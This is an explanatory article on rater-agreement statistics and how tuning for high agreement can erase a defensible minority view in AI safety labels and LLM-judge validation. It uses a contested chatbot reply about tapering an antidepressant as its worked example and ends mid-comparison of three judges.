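# How tuning an evaluation for high rater agreement can erase legitimate disagreement

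## Ratings, agreement coefficients and why evaluators want high agreement

AI developers rely on human raters to mark chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, comments as toxic or harmless, and summaries as good or poor. They use these ratings to train and compare models. Raters often disagree. Evaluators commonly summarize the level of agreement in a single number, called an agreement coefficient, and treat a high value as a sign of good data. But an evaluator who adjusts the rules until that number rises may also remove the judgments of a minority who had good reasons for them.

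Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel better and want to stop taking an antidepressant. The chatbot suggests halving the dose for two weeks and then stopping, and adds that a doctor can advise. Ten careful raters read the reply. Seven call it safe because it recommends tapering and mentions a doctor. Three call it unsafe because two weeks is too short for some drugs and doses, and the user may follow the schedule without asking anyone. The reply is a contested item, meaning one that careful raters judge differently.

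Many benchmarks store only one answer per item, called the gold label. Evaluators therefore need a rule for combining several raters' answers into one, and a common choice is majority vote. If seven raters answer "safe" and three answer "unsafe", the majority vote is "safe". Under a rule that three objections are enough, the same ten answers would produce the label "unsafe".

If a benchmark of 1,000 replies contains 50 like this, and all raters call the other 950 safe, the chatbot scores 100% safe by majority vote but 98.5% when the individual answers are averaged. An evaluator may also use the gold labels to test an automatic safety filter. A filter that flags the 50 replies, as three raters in ten did, is marked wrong on all of them and can score at most 95%.

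### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Some of those matches are luck. Two raters who each call 90% of replies safe at random, without reading them, will match on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if the two raters answered independently, each keeping their own proportions of safe and unsafe ratings. Kappa is 1 when the raters always match, 0 when they match as often as expected by chance, and negative when they match less often than that.

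For example, two raters label ten replies. Both say "safe" on six and "unsafe" on two, and they disagree on the other two, with each rater saying "safe" once. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater says "safe" seven times and "unsafe" three times, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of items. If both raters say "safe" on eight replies and split on the other two as before, they still match on eight out of ten, but chance agreement is now 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, calls this a known paradox of kappa and points to Gwet's AC1 and AC2, which are steadier when one category dominates. Safety data often have this imbalance, with few unsafe replies among many safe ones.

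Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that systematic disagreement can inflate kappa, because chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater gives each rating. If the second rater is stricter on both of the disputed replies among the ten, instead of on just one, observed agreement stays at 0.80, but chance agreement drops to 0.56 and kappa rises slightly, to 0.55.

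Fleiss's kappa covers more than two raters. For each item it starts from the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer. If n raters judge an item and nⱼ of them choose category j, that share is

Pᵢ = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1)

For the antidepressant reply, this share is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 0.53, or 24 matching pairs out of 45. A unanimous item has a share of 1. The average share over all items replaces Pₒ in Cohen's formula, and chance agreement is the sum of the squared pooled proportions of each category.

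Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a tool for any situation in which two or more raters or instruments describe the same objects. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the user chooses how much each disagreement counts. For plain categories, any mismatch counts as 1. Numerical scores usually use the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

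That choice can change the result a lot. In Hayes and Krippendorff's worked example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.76 if the four points are treated as an ordered scale but 0.48 if they are treated as unrelated categories, because most of the differing ratings were only one step apart.

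### One rater, or the average of many

For numerical scores, such as harm on a scale from 1 to 7, evaluators often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It divides the variance of the ratings into parts. Call the variance between items I, the variance in raters' general strictness R, and everything left over E. For a single rater:

ICC = I / (I + R + E)

Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark explain in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that when each rater scores each item once, the leftover term, E, contains both random error and each rater's particular reaction to each item, and the two can't be separated. They also note that researchers typically treat differences between raters as noise. If three raters who know something about antidepressants score a reply as more harmful than the other raters do, their scores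 would therefore add to E, just as three misclicks would.

If the evaluator plans to use the mean of k raters, the rater-related variance shrinks accordingly:

ICC = I / (I + (R + E) / k)

With I = 1, R = 0.5 and E = 1.5, the same scores give an ICC of 0.33 for one rater and 0.83 for the mean of ten raters.

Gaps this large occur in practice. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, the ICC for the dogs' "control" was 0.168 for a single rater and 0.752 for the average of fifteen. The average was above the study's cut-off of 0.7 for good reliability, even though two raters' scores correlated at −0.66, so one tended to give lower scores to the dogs the other scored higher. The gap was smaller in a medical paper, *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, where the mean ICC was 0.73 for one reviewer and 0.91 for the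 average of four.

The single-rater ICC indicates whether one rater could stand in for another. The average-rating ICC indicates whether a new panel of the same size would arrive at about the same mean, and it can be high even when individual raters disagree widely. A gold label can likewise be fairly reproducible even when many raters object to it. If 30% of all potential raters would call the antidepressant reply unsafe, a new panel of ten will produce a "safe" majority about 85% of the time, a tie about 10% of the time and an "unsafe" majority about 5% of the time.

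Evaluators also have to choose between absolute agreement and consistency. If one rater always scores harm two points higher than another, they rank every reply in the same order and are perfectly consistent, but they never give the same score. A consistency ICC leaves the strictness term R out of the formula, which raises the single-rater figure in the example above from 0.33 to 0.40. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both versions, since a consistency ICC above the absolute one shows systematic differences between raters.

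The appropriate version depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of attractiveness ratings, where consistency is enough for picking the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but selecting faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. A safety threshold is also a fixed score. If a developer blocks every reply rated 5 or more for harm, a two-point difference in strictness between raters changes which replies users see.

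### Where the cut-offs come from

A coefficient of 0.6 means little by itself, so evaluators turn to published bands.

| Coefficient | Bands | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; 0.81–1 almost perfect | Landis and Koch, 1977 |
| Alpha | below 0.67 discount; 0.67–0.80 tentative conclusions; above 0.80 definite conclusions | Krippendorff, 1980 |
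| ICC | below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75–1 excellent | Cicchetti, 1994 |
| ICC | below 0.50 poor; 0.50–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.90 good; above 0.90 excellent | Koo and Li, 2016 |

The kappa labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which used diagnoses by two neurologists to illustrate a statistical method. The neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, had sorted the same patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. On the 149 Winnipeg patients, the two agreed 43% of the time. The Winnipeg neurologist put 84 in the "certain" class and the New Orleans neurologist only 44. Cohen's formula gives a kappa of about 0.21. Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for such values, so they offered the labels as benchmarks for discussing that one example and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary".

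Krippendorff's figures of 0.67 and 0.80 came from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, with the caveat that acceptable values vary with the method and the question. Cicchetti wrote for clinicians choosing a psychological test, and presented the advice as "simple rules of thumb" drawn from experience in developing tests. The test publisher Pearson (2017) still used those bands to interpret ICCs in a technical document on its Vineland scales.

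*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) sets stricter bands than Cicchetti's, while stating that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. An ICC of 0.76, which is excellent under Cicchetti's scheme, is only good under theirs. Ten Hove and colleagues report that agreement on a single dataset can be rated anywhere from poor to almost perfect, depending on which coefficient the researcher picks.

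The coefficient itself is also inexact. Alpha in the newspaper example was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff put the probability that the true value lies below 0.70 at about 1%, and below 0.80 at about 95%. Whether the data are good enough therefore depends on the minimum the research problem requires, which the statistics do not determine. Conventional thresholds persist nonetheless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build AI agents, describes kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as strong.

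### What agreement is good for, and what it leaves open

Evaluators have sound reasons to measure agreement and to worry when it is low. Hayes and Krippendorff give the basic reason, which is that data can reflect either the things the raters were describing or quirks of the raters that nobody could reproduce. If independent raters with the same instructions give the same answers, the second explanation becomes hard to believe. Ten Hove and colleagues list biased estimates, weaker statistical tests and wrong diagnostic decisions as consequences of unreliable scores.

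A coefficient can also help an evaluator find out what went wrong. A rater who clicks at random will have a kappa near zero with everyone else. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated part, and alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches that did not differ in task, guidelines, topic or annotation round. Agreement was substantial where three particular raters worked together and much lower where one other rater took part. The figures alone do not establish whether that rater was careless or had a different but defensible reading of the task.

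Vague instructions can also lower agreement. Two board-certified radiologists rated the output of *MedTutor* (2026), a system that produces teaching material for medical trainees. Alpha was 0.661 for one model's textbook summaries but only 0.048 for the quality of the multiple-choice questions. The developers concluded that the criteria for questions might need more detailed guidelines, which is plausible because the same two experts agreed more closely on other parts of the output.

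Raters sometimes disagree because of a flaw in the scale. The raters behind *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of scored student essays, could give half points, but the half-point scores had no descriptions. On every trait, between 31% and 40% of the essays received two scores exactly half a point apart, and on most traits only 6–12% differed by more than that. The raters suggested describing the half points and adding more examples to the training. Fixing a scale this way doesn't require anyone to give up a considered opinion.

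Raters can have a low coefficient even when their scores are close. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), alpha for the coherence of written justifications was −0.043, worse than chance, although 92% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other on a 0-to-10 scale. Nearly all the justifications received similar scores, so there was little variation between items for the raters to agree about. Koo and Li warn of the same effect for the ICC.

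All of this concerns reliability, which is whether raters give the same answer. Validity is whether that answer measures what it should. Ratings that change at random from one rater to the next cannot measure anything well, but reliability does not guarantee validity. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the items or differing interpretations.

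The antidepressant reply illustrates the difference. Suppose the evaluator is unhappy that the raters split seven to three, and adds an instruction that any reply mentioning a doctor counts as safe. All ten raters can easily apply that rule, so their agreement on the reply becomes perfect, but they no longer have to consider whether two weeks is long enough to come off the drug.

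## How thresholds, filters and voting rules raise agreement without changing anyone's mind

Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 chatbot replies without making any accidental errors. All ten call 30 replies unsafe and another 50 safe. The remaining 20 resemble the antidepressant reply. The same three "strict" raters call all 20 unsafe, for reasons they could defend, and the other seven call them safe.

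To get Fleiss's kappa, start with the matching pairs. Their share is 1 for each of the 80 undisputed replies and 0.53 for each contested one, which makes an average of 0.907. The raters gave 360 "unsafe" ratings and 640 "safe" ones, so chance agreement is 0.36² + 0.64² = 0.539. Hence

κ = (0.907 − 0.539) / (1 − 0.539) = 0.80

This level of agreement is substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. It still falls short for an evaluator who has promised a client 0.85 or 0.90, but the evaluator can raise the figure in several ways without asking any rater to look at a reply again.

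### Removing raters or replies

If the evaluator drops the three strict raters, the other seven agree on everything and kappa is 1.00. If the evaluator keeps all ten raters and drops the 20 contested replies, kappa is also 1.00. Both datasets contain 30 unsafe replies, but the first has 70 safe replies and the second has 50.

That difference matters when somebody uses the labels. Suppose a developer tests an automatic filter that flags all 50 replies the strict raters consider unsafe. If the strict raters are removed, 20 of those flags count as false alarms and the filter's accuracy is 80%. If the contested replies are removed instead, its accuracy is 100%, but a laxer filter that flags only 30 replies also scores 100%, because the two filters differ only on the replies that were removed.

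An evaluator can exclude a group of raters without meaning to silence anyone, for example by following the rule "drop whichever rater's removal raises kappa most". Dropping one of the three strict raters raises kappa from 0.80 to 0.83, dropping a second raises it to 0.89, and dropping the third raises it to 1.00. Dropping one of the other seven first would lower it to 0.78, so the rule removes the strict raters one after another. But the strict raters also agree perfectly among themselves. An evaluator who kept only those three would report the same kappa of 1.00, with 50 unsafe replies instead of 30.

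Screening raters by their average agreement with everyone else has the same effect. A strict rater matches the other two strict raters on every reply and the remaining seven on 80% of replies, for an average of 84%. Each of the seven averages 93%. A cut-off of 90% therefore removes all three strict raters and keeps the other seven. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, lists low disagreement with other raters among the usual proxies for a suitable rater, along with past accuracy and speed.

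Some projects screen raters before the work starts. For *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that look up documents before answering, 32 raters took a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%, and all of them passed. They were recording features of published papers, and an answer key is easier to defend for that task than for judging medical risk. If an evaluator built such a test from the 100 replies and used the majority's answers as the key, the strict raters would score 80% and be excluded.

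Recruitment can raise agreement before rating begins. James warns that expert groups with similar backgrounds may agree closely while sharing the same biases. If all ten recruits happen to think like the seven, kappa is 1.00 from the first day, and a later auditor will find no deleted ratings to investigate.

### Voting

Majority vote keeps all the raters and all the replies. It labels the 20 contested replies safe, seven votes to three, so only 30 replies have a gold label of unsafe. Those 30 include every reply that the seven raters consider unsafe, but they leave out 20 of the 50, or 40%, that the three strict raters consider unsafe.

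Of the 1,000 individual ratings, 940 match the gold label, and all 60 mismatches come from three people and concern the same 20 replies. A reader who sees only "94% agreement with the final label" might mistake this pattern for scattered slips. An evaluator who then picks an LLM judge by its match with the gold label will prefer one that flags 30 replies over one that flags 50.

Voting also makes the labels more reproducible. To measure this directly, Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, propose collecting a second set of ratings, combining both sets by the same rule, and calculating the agreement between the two combined results. Suppose 30% of the raters in a large pool share the strict standard, and the evaluator draws a new panel from that pool for each reply. The expected results for the 100 replies are as follows.

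| Raters per reply | Kappa between two panels' majority votes | Contested replies labelled unsafe, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 2.0 |

(The single-rater figure is slightly above 0.80 because two random draws from a large pool can both come from the same group a little more often than two different people out of ten.)

A larger panel is less likely to contain a strict majority, which raises kappa and also makes the strict view rarer in the labels. This is an improvement for someone who wants the majority's verdict, but it makes the labels worse for estimating how many users would object to the chatbot's replies. With one rater per reply, 30% of the contested replies are labeled unsafe, which is the right proportion even though each label depends on which rater happened to be assigned. With nine raters, only 10% are labeled unsafe.

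Discussing answers before recording them has a similar effect on the agreement coefficient. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports a kappa of 1.00 for fifteen free-text fields, but warns that the text was entered by consensus, so the figure does not estimate independent reliability. If the ten raters argued about the antidepressant reply and then each entered the group's verdict, their agreement would also be perfect, whether or not the three had been persuaded.

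### Moving the threshold and merging categories

The raters now score severity from 1 to 5. Everyone gives a 5 to the 30 unsafe replies and a 1 to the 50 safe ones. Each contested reply gets a 2 from the seven and a 4 from the strict raters. The evaluator has to choose a cutoff to turn these scores into labels, and kappa depends on that cutoff.

| How the evaluator treats the scores | Kappa | Result |
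|---|---|---|
| Five separate categories | 0.85 | No safe-or-unsafe label yet |
| Unsafe from 3 up | 0.80 | 30 unsafe, 50 safe, 20 in dispute |
| Unsafe from 2 up | 1.00 | 50 unsafe, 50 safe |
| Unsafe only at 5 | 1.00 | 30 unsafe, 70 safe |
| 1 safe, 2 to 4 borderline, 5 unsafe | 1.00 | 30 unsafe, 20 borderline, 50 safe |

A chatbot developer who blocks unsafe replies would block 50 under "unsafe from 2 up" and 30 under "unsafe only at 5". Kappa is 1.00 for both policies, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The low threshold hides the fact that the seven raters saw only a mild problem, and the high threshold hides the fact that the strict raters saw a serious one. Tuning for agreement can therefore favour a strict minority as easily as it can overrule one. To choose between the policies, the developer would have to compare the harm from letting a bad reply through with the harm from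 blocking a useful one, and the ratings measure neither.

Of the three two-way splits, only the one at the middle threshold leaves the dispute visible, but it has the lowest kappa of all. An evaluator who tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the highest kappa will discard the middle one.

A threshold on the number of objections raises the same issue. Suppose the evaluator keeps the cut-off at 3 and counts how many raters object to each reply. If three objections are enough to label a reply unsafe, 50 replies are unsafe. If four are needed, 30 are. Both rules give each reply a single label, so the published dataset contains no disagreement to measure.

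Merging categories doesn't always raise kappa. Going from five categories to two at the middle threshold lowers it from 0.85 to 0.80. The raters agree just as often as before, but with fewer categories they would agree more often by chance (0.54 instead of 0.36). Merging 2, 3 and 4 into "borderline" raises kappa to 1.00 because the merged category happens to cover both sides of the dispute. This is a less drastic way to reach a perfect score, since the 20 replies remain a separate group. But a reader of the merged data would think that ten people shared a middling opinion, when three of them were one step from the top of the scale.

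The evaluator could also keep the full scale and switch to a different agreement coefficient. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is 0.94 for these scores, because the squared gap between 2 and 4 is small compared with the squared gap between 1 and 5.

### Changing the mix of items

Kappa also changes when the evaluator keeps every rating the same and changes only which items go into the test, because it depends on prevalence (how common each category is). Feinstein and Cicchetti described this dependence in 1990, and also described how kappa can rise when raters differ systematically. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates both effects with pairs of raters who each sort 100 cases into "yes" and "no".

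In one pair of tables, two raters agree on 85 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.70 when they share 40 "yes" and 45 "no" answers, but 0.32 when they share 80 "yes" and 5 "no" answers. In another pair of tables, the raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. Kappa is 0.13 when they say "yes" at similar rates (60 and 70 times) and 0.26 when one says it 60 times and the other 30.

Fleiss-type kappas have the same weakness. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that they are higher when raters use all categories about equally often. In the example of 100 replies, if the 20 contested replies and the raters' opinions of them stay the same, and the 80 undisputed replies consist of 75 safe and 5 unsafe ones, kappa is 0.52. Replacing 39 of those safe replies with plainly unsafe ones raises kappa to 0.81, although the raters still disagree about the same 20 replies.

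Adding easy items can also raise agreement by diluting the hard ones. If the evaluator adds 100 undisputed replies to the original set, half safe and half unsafe, kappa rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The evaluator doesn't have to delete anything, and in a methods section the change would look like a larger sample.

Composition matters even more because evaluators often measure agreement on only part of the data. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes the standard procedure for language data: write guidelines, have two or more raters label a sample, revise until agreement is high enough, then have a single rater label each item. Passonneau and Carpenter observe that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether the sample represents the rest. If contested replies are rarer in the sample than in the full dataset, the agreement coefficient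 overstates how well raters would agree on the full dataset.

The evaluator can also replace kappa with a steadier coefficient. For the unbalanced table in which kappa is 0.32, Shankar and Bangdiwala calculate 0.81 for Gwet's AC1, 0.70 for a prevalence-adjusted kappa and 0.82 for the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised and both recommend. There are good reasons to use one of these when unsafe replies are rare. But with the mix of 75 safe, 5 unsafe and 20 contested replies, switching from kappa to AC1 would raise the reported figure from 0.52 to 0.88. An evaluator who switches after seeing the first figure can pass a threshold that the same ratings failed under kappa, so it is better to choose the coefficient before collecting the ratings.

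### Averaging scores

With numerical scores, averaging plays the part that voting plays with labels, and a short derivation shows how much it adds. Keep I for the variance between items and write U for the rater-related variance, R + E. The ICC for one rater is

r = I / (I + U), so U = I(1 − r) / r

For the mean of k independent raters, U shrinks to U/k, and the ICC becomes

I / (I + U/k) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)/(kr)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

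This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For a single-rater ICC of 0.27, it gives

- three raters: (3 × 0.27) / (1 + 2 × 0.27) = 0.53
- nine raters: (9 × 0.27) / (1 + 8 × 0.27) = 0.77

On Cicchetti's bands, reliability goes from poor to fair to excellent, although the raters and their opinions stay the same. The formula can also be used to calculate how many raters a target requires. An evaluator who starts from r = 0.27 needs 11 raters to reach 0.80 and 25 to reach 0.90. As long as r is above zero, adding enough raters will reach any target below 1.

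Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated 353 word pairs for similarity. The ICC was 0.590 for a single rater and 0.950 for the mean of all 13. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Agreement between the two sets, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for the means. A Spearman-Brown curve they calculated from just two ratings per pair closely matched the measured gains.

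Wong and Paritosh use this to defend averaging. They argue that researchers who work with WordSim-353 use only the means, so the reliability of the means is what matters to them, and that a low single-rater value may give subjective datasets an undeserved bad reputation. This is a fair argument for word similarity, where it makes sense to want the mean of 13 opinions. They also expect some readers to be uneasy about raising reliability through extra ratings instead of better guidelines, and they advise reporting both the single-rater reliability and the reliability of the means. They leave open whether cut-offs like those of Landis and Koch should apply to averaged ratings.

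The gap for "control" in the search-dog study was typical of the 13 aspects of the dogs' work that the raters scored. No single-rater ICC reached the 0.7 cut-off (the highest was 0.470), but 12 of the 13 ICCs for averaged ratings did. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* adds that full confidence would require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 0.7 too, and only six of the ICCs for averaged ratings met that requirement.

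Averaging ratings can give a reproducible score that no rater chose. On the severity scale, seven raters score the contested replies 2 and the strict raters score them 4, for a mean of 2.6. Adding raters from the same pool makes the estimate of that mean more precise. If the evaluator then labels every score of 3 or more unsafe, the contested replies are labelled safe, just as they were under the majority vote.

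### Choosing the form of the ICC

The evaluator has one more choice to make with numerical scores. Suppose a lenient rater scores five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for harm on a seven-point scale, and a strict colleague scores the same replies 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The variance between replies (I) is 2.5, the variance in strictness (R) is 2, and nothing is left over. The two common single-rater forms are then

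- consistency: I / I = 1.00
- absolute agreement: I / (I + R) = 2.5 / 4.5 = 0.56

Only the absolute-agreement ICC counts the constant two-point gap between the raters as disagreement. The consistency ICC is perfect, even though at a blocking threshold of 5 the lenient rater's scores would block one reply and the strict rater's scores would block three.

An older form, the one-way ICC, assumes that raters do not differ systematically. For these ten scores it is 0.43. Liljequist and colleagues show that when raters do differ systematically, it doesn't estimate either of the other two quantities, and they say researchers should not use it in that case. The same ten scores therefore give an ICC of 0.43, 0.56 or 1.00 depending on the form, and readers can't tell which form a paper used if it reports only "the ICC".

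Evaluators can combine a consistency measure with averaging, sometimes without noticing. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that Cronbach's alpha, a popular coefficient in psychology, is the consistency ICC for the mean of several raters. Alpha therefore rises with the number of raters and doesn't reflect differences in their strictness.

### Weighting raters by their closeness to the consensus

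Some evaluators keep every rater but give some less influence. In the simplest version, each rater's weight is the share of items on which that rater matches the majority. The strict raters get a weight of 0.8 and the others get 1, so the "unsafe" share of the vote on a contested reply falls from 30% to 26%.

A more powerful method goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were dealing with patient records, in which several doctors may note different answers to the same question and nobody knows the true one. Their model assumes that each item has one true label. Each rater has a table of error rates, such as the chance of saying "safe" when the truth is "unsafe". The computer estimates labels and error rates together:

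1. Start with provisional labels, for instance from majority vote.
2. Estimate how common each label is, and each rater's error rates, as if the provisional labels were true.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes's rule. The probability that an item's true label is c is proportional to

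π(c) × θ₁(c, y₁) × θ₂(c, y₂) × …

where π(c) is how common label c is, y₁ is the first rater's answer, and θ₁(c, y₁) is the probability that this rater gives that answer when the truth is c. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with three raters in which label 1 applies to 20% of items and label 2 to 80%. Two raters choose label 1 and one chooses label 2. The two have high error rates and favour the rarer label, so the products come to 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.0768 for label 2. Label 1 has only an 11% chance of being right, despite its majority.

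Combining raters' labels is valuable when each item has a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve raters, two of them adversarial, who sort items that each have one true class. With five raters per item, majority vote recovers 87.3% of the true classes and the Dawid-Skene model recovers 94.4%. When mediocre raters replace the adversarial ones, the model's lead over majority vote shrinks to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to real crowdsourced labels for the senses of 45 English words. Most of the resulting labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly, and the crowdsourced data cost less than half as much as data collected by the conventional method.

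With the 100 replies, the model goes wrong in the first round. It takes its provisional labels from the majority, so 70 replies count as safe. Each of the three strict raters called 20 of those 70 unsafe, so the model estimates a false-alarm rate of 29% for each of them, even though they made no mistakes. It estimates no errors for the other seven. When it updates the label of a contested reply, "unsafe" would require all seven apparently perfect raters to have missed the danger. The model gives that a probability of zero, so it keeps the majority label and the estimated error rates never change.

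The ratings suggest that the estimate is wrong. If each of the three strict raters raised false alarms at random on 29% of safe replies, all three would flag the same reply only about 2.3% of the time, or on one or two replies out of 70, but they did so on 20. The standard model does not use this pattern because it assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. A model with a third kind of item, "unsafe to these three raters only", would fit the ratings perfectly.

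The method mistakes disagreement for unreliability when some items have more than one defensible answer, a group of raters consistently gives the less common answer on those items, and the other raters outnumber them or look more consistent. Munir and colleagues call this mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes inferring reliability from agreement with peers as "a popularity contest for labels".

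In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested the condition in a larger simulation. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. On some items the two groups held opposite opinions. Each item received five ratings, and some raters answered at random part of the time. As the share of divisive items grew, majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model and three related models still recovered the majority's opinions but got more and more of the minority's wrong. Even if no rater answered at random, majority vote would return the minority's opinion on only about 6% of divisive items, because five raters drawn from this pool rarely include three or more from the minority.

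Their model, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group. Its estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the simulated values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a single-truth model. But the evaluator has to know which group each rater belongs to, and the simulation followed NUTMEG's assumption that attentive raters in the same group all give the same answer. In a real panel, the three raters who object to the two-week taper might share nothing that a demographic form would record.

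### Mistaken raters would produce the same numbers

Suppose instead that the strict raters had misunderstood the instructions and thought any reply about changing a prescription was unsafe. They could have produced the same 1,000 ratings. Kappa would still be 0.80, and removing these raters would still raise it to 1.00. This time, removing them would improve the labels, because the 20 replies would be safe by the evaluator's intended standard.

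No coefficient can distinguish these two situations, because it depends only on the ratings, which are identical in both. A rise from 0.80 to 1.00 can mean better labels or worse ones. Passonneau and Carpenter likewise call high agreement beyond chance "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good gold labels. They point out that on a task with two options, two raters who always choose the wrong one agree perfectly. One of the two researchers had seen a milder version of this while helping to build a collection of texts with the names marked. Raters tended to overlook the same difficult names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

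A single constructed example can refute the rule that a higher coefficient means better labels, but it can't show how often evaluators lose sound judgments this way, because the 20 contested replies and the three consistent dissenters were assumptions. Estimating that frequency requires real ratings with each rater's answers kept separate, and some record of why the dissenters disagreed.

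## Simulations of choosing a judge and a number of raters

A simulation starts from real ratings rather than a constructed example. The researcher varies one choice, such as the measure for picking an LLM judge or the number of raters per item, and checks how much the conclusions change. The results still depend on what the researcher assumes about the raters.

The usual way to check an LLM judge is to measure how often it matches the gold labels. This works if each item has one correct answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that it can fail badly if several answers are reasonable, and they attribute much of the problem to the form of the question.

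### One answer, or every reasonable answer

Most rating tasks use forced choice, in which the rater must pick a single option. Raters can instead select every option that could reasonably apply, and Guerdan and colleagues call the selected options a response set. A safe-or-unsafe question has three possible response sets: safe only, unsafe only, and both.

Suppose a large pool of raters reads the antidepressant reply, and 20% find only "safe" reasonable, 30% find only "unsafe" reasonable, and 50% could defend either answer. If the raters who could defend either answer all pick "safe" when forced to choose, the result is 70% safe and 30% unsafe, the same split as in the panel of ten. If they divide evenly instead, the result is 45% safe and 55% unsafe, so the majority label changes even though no rater's opinion of the reply has changed.

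Guerdan and colleagues write this as a product of three parts:

O = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought, so it reflects real differences in interpretation. E contains error rates, such as the chance that a rater overlooks an option. F describes how raters choose a single answer from their response set, including how the undecided 50% answer, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. If one in ten of the raters who find only "unsafe" reasonable misread the reply and record "safe", this error moves 3% of the pool and the split becomes 73 to 27.

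An evaluator who sees only the 70–30 split can't infer θ, because the split would look the same if 70% of raters found only "safe" reasonable and 30% found only "unsafe" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own option. Adding a "maybe" option, clearly defined as finding both answers reasonable, would fully specify the safe-or-unsafe question.

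### How the judge with the best agreement can make worse decisions

Developers who use judges to decide which outputs to block need a threshold. In this framework, a developer blocks a reply if at least a share τ of raters include "unsafe" in their response sets. The value of τ is a policy choice. At τ = 0.5, the developer would block the antidepressant reply, because 80% of the pool consider "unsafe" a reasonable answer, even though only 30% pick it when they have to choose one answer.

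This example uses the same 100 replies and assumes that the 20 contested ones divide the pool in this way. The majority of forced choices still gives 30 gold labels of "unsafe", but the response sets, at τ = 0.5, give 50 replies to block. Three LLM judges answer each question many times in both formats. All three get the 80 undisputed replies right and differ only on the contested ones. The table's middle columns show how often each judge answers "unsafe" on those 20.

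| | "Unsafe" in forced choice | "Unsafe" in response set | Most frequent answer matches gold label, all 100 | Same decision as human response sets, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 80% | – | – |
| Judge A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Judge B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Judge C | 30% | 30% | 100% | 80% |

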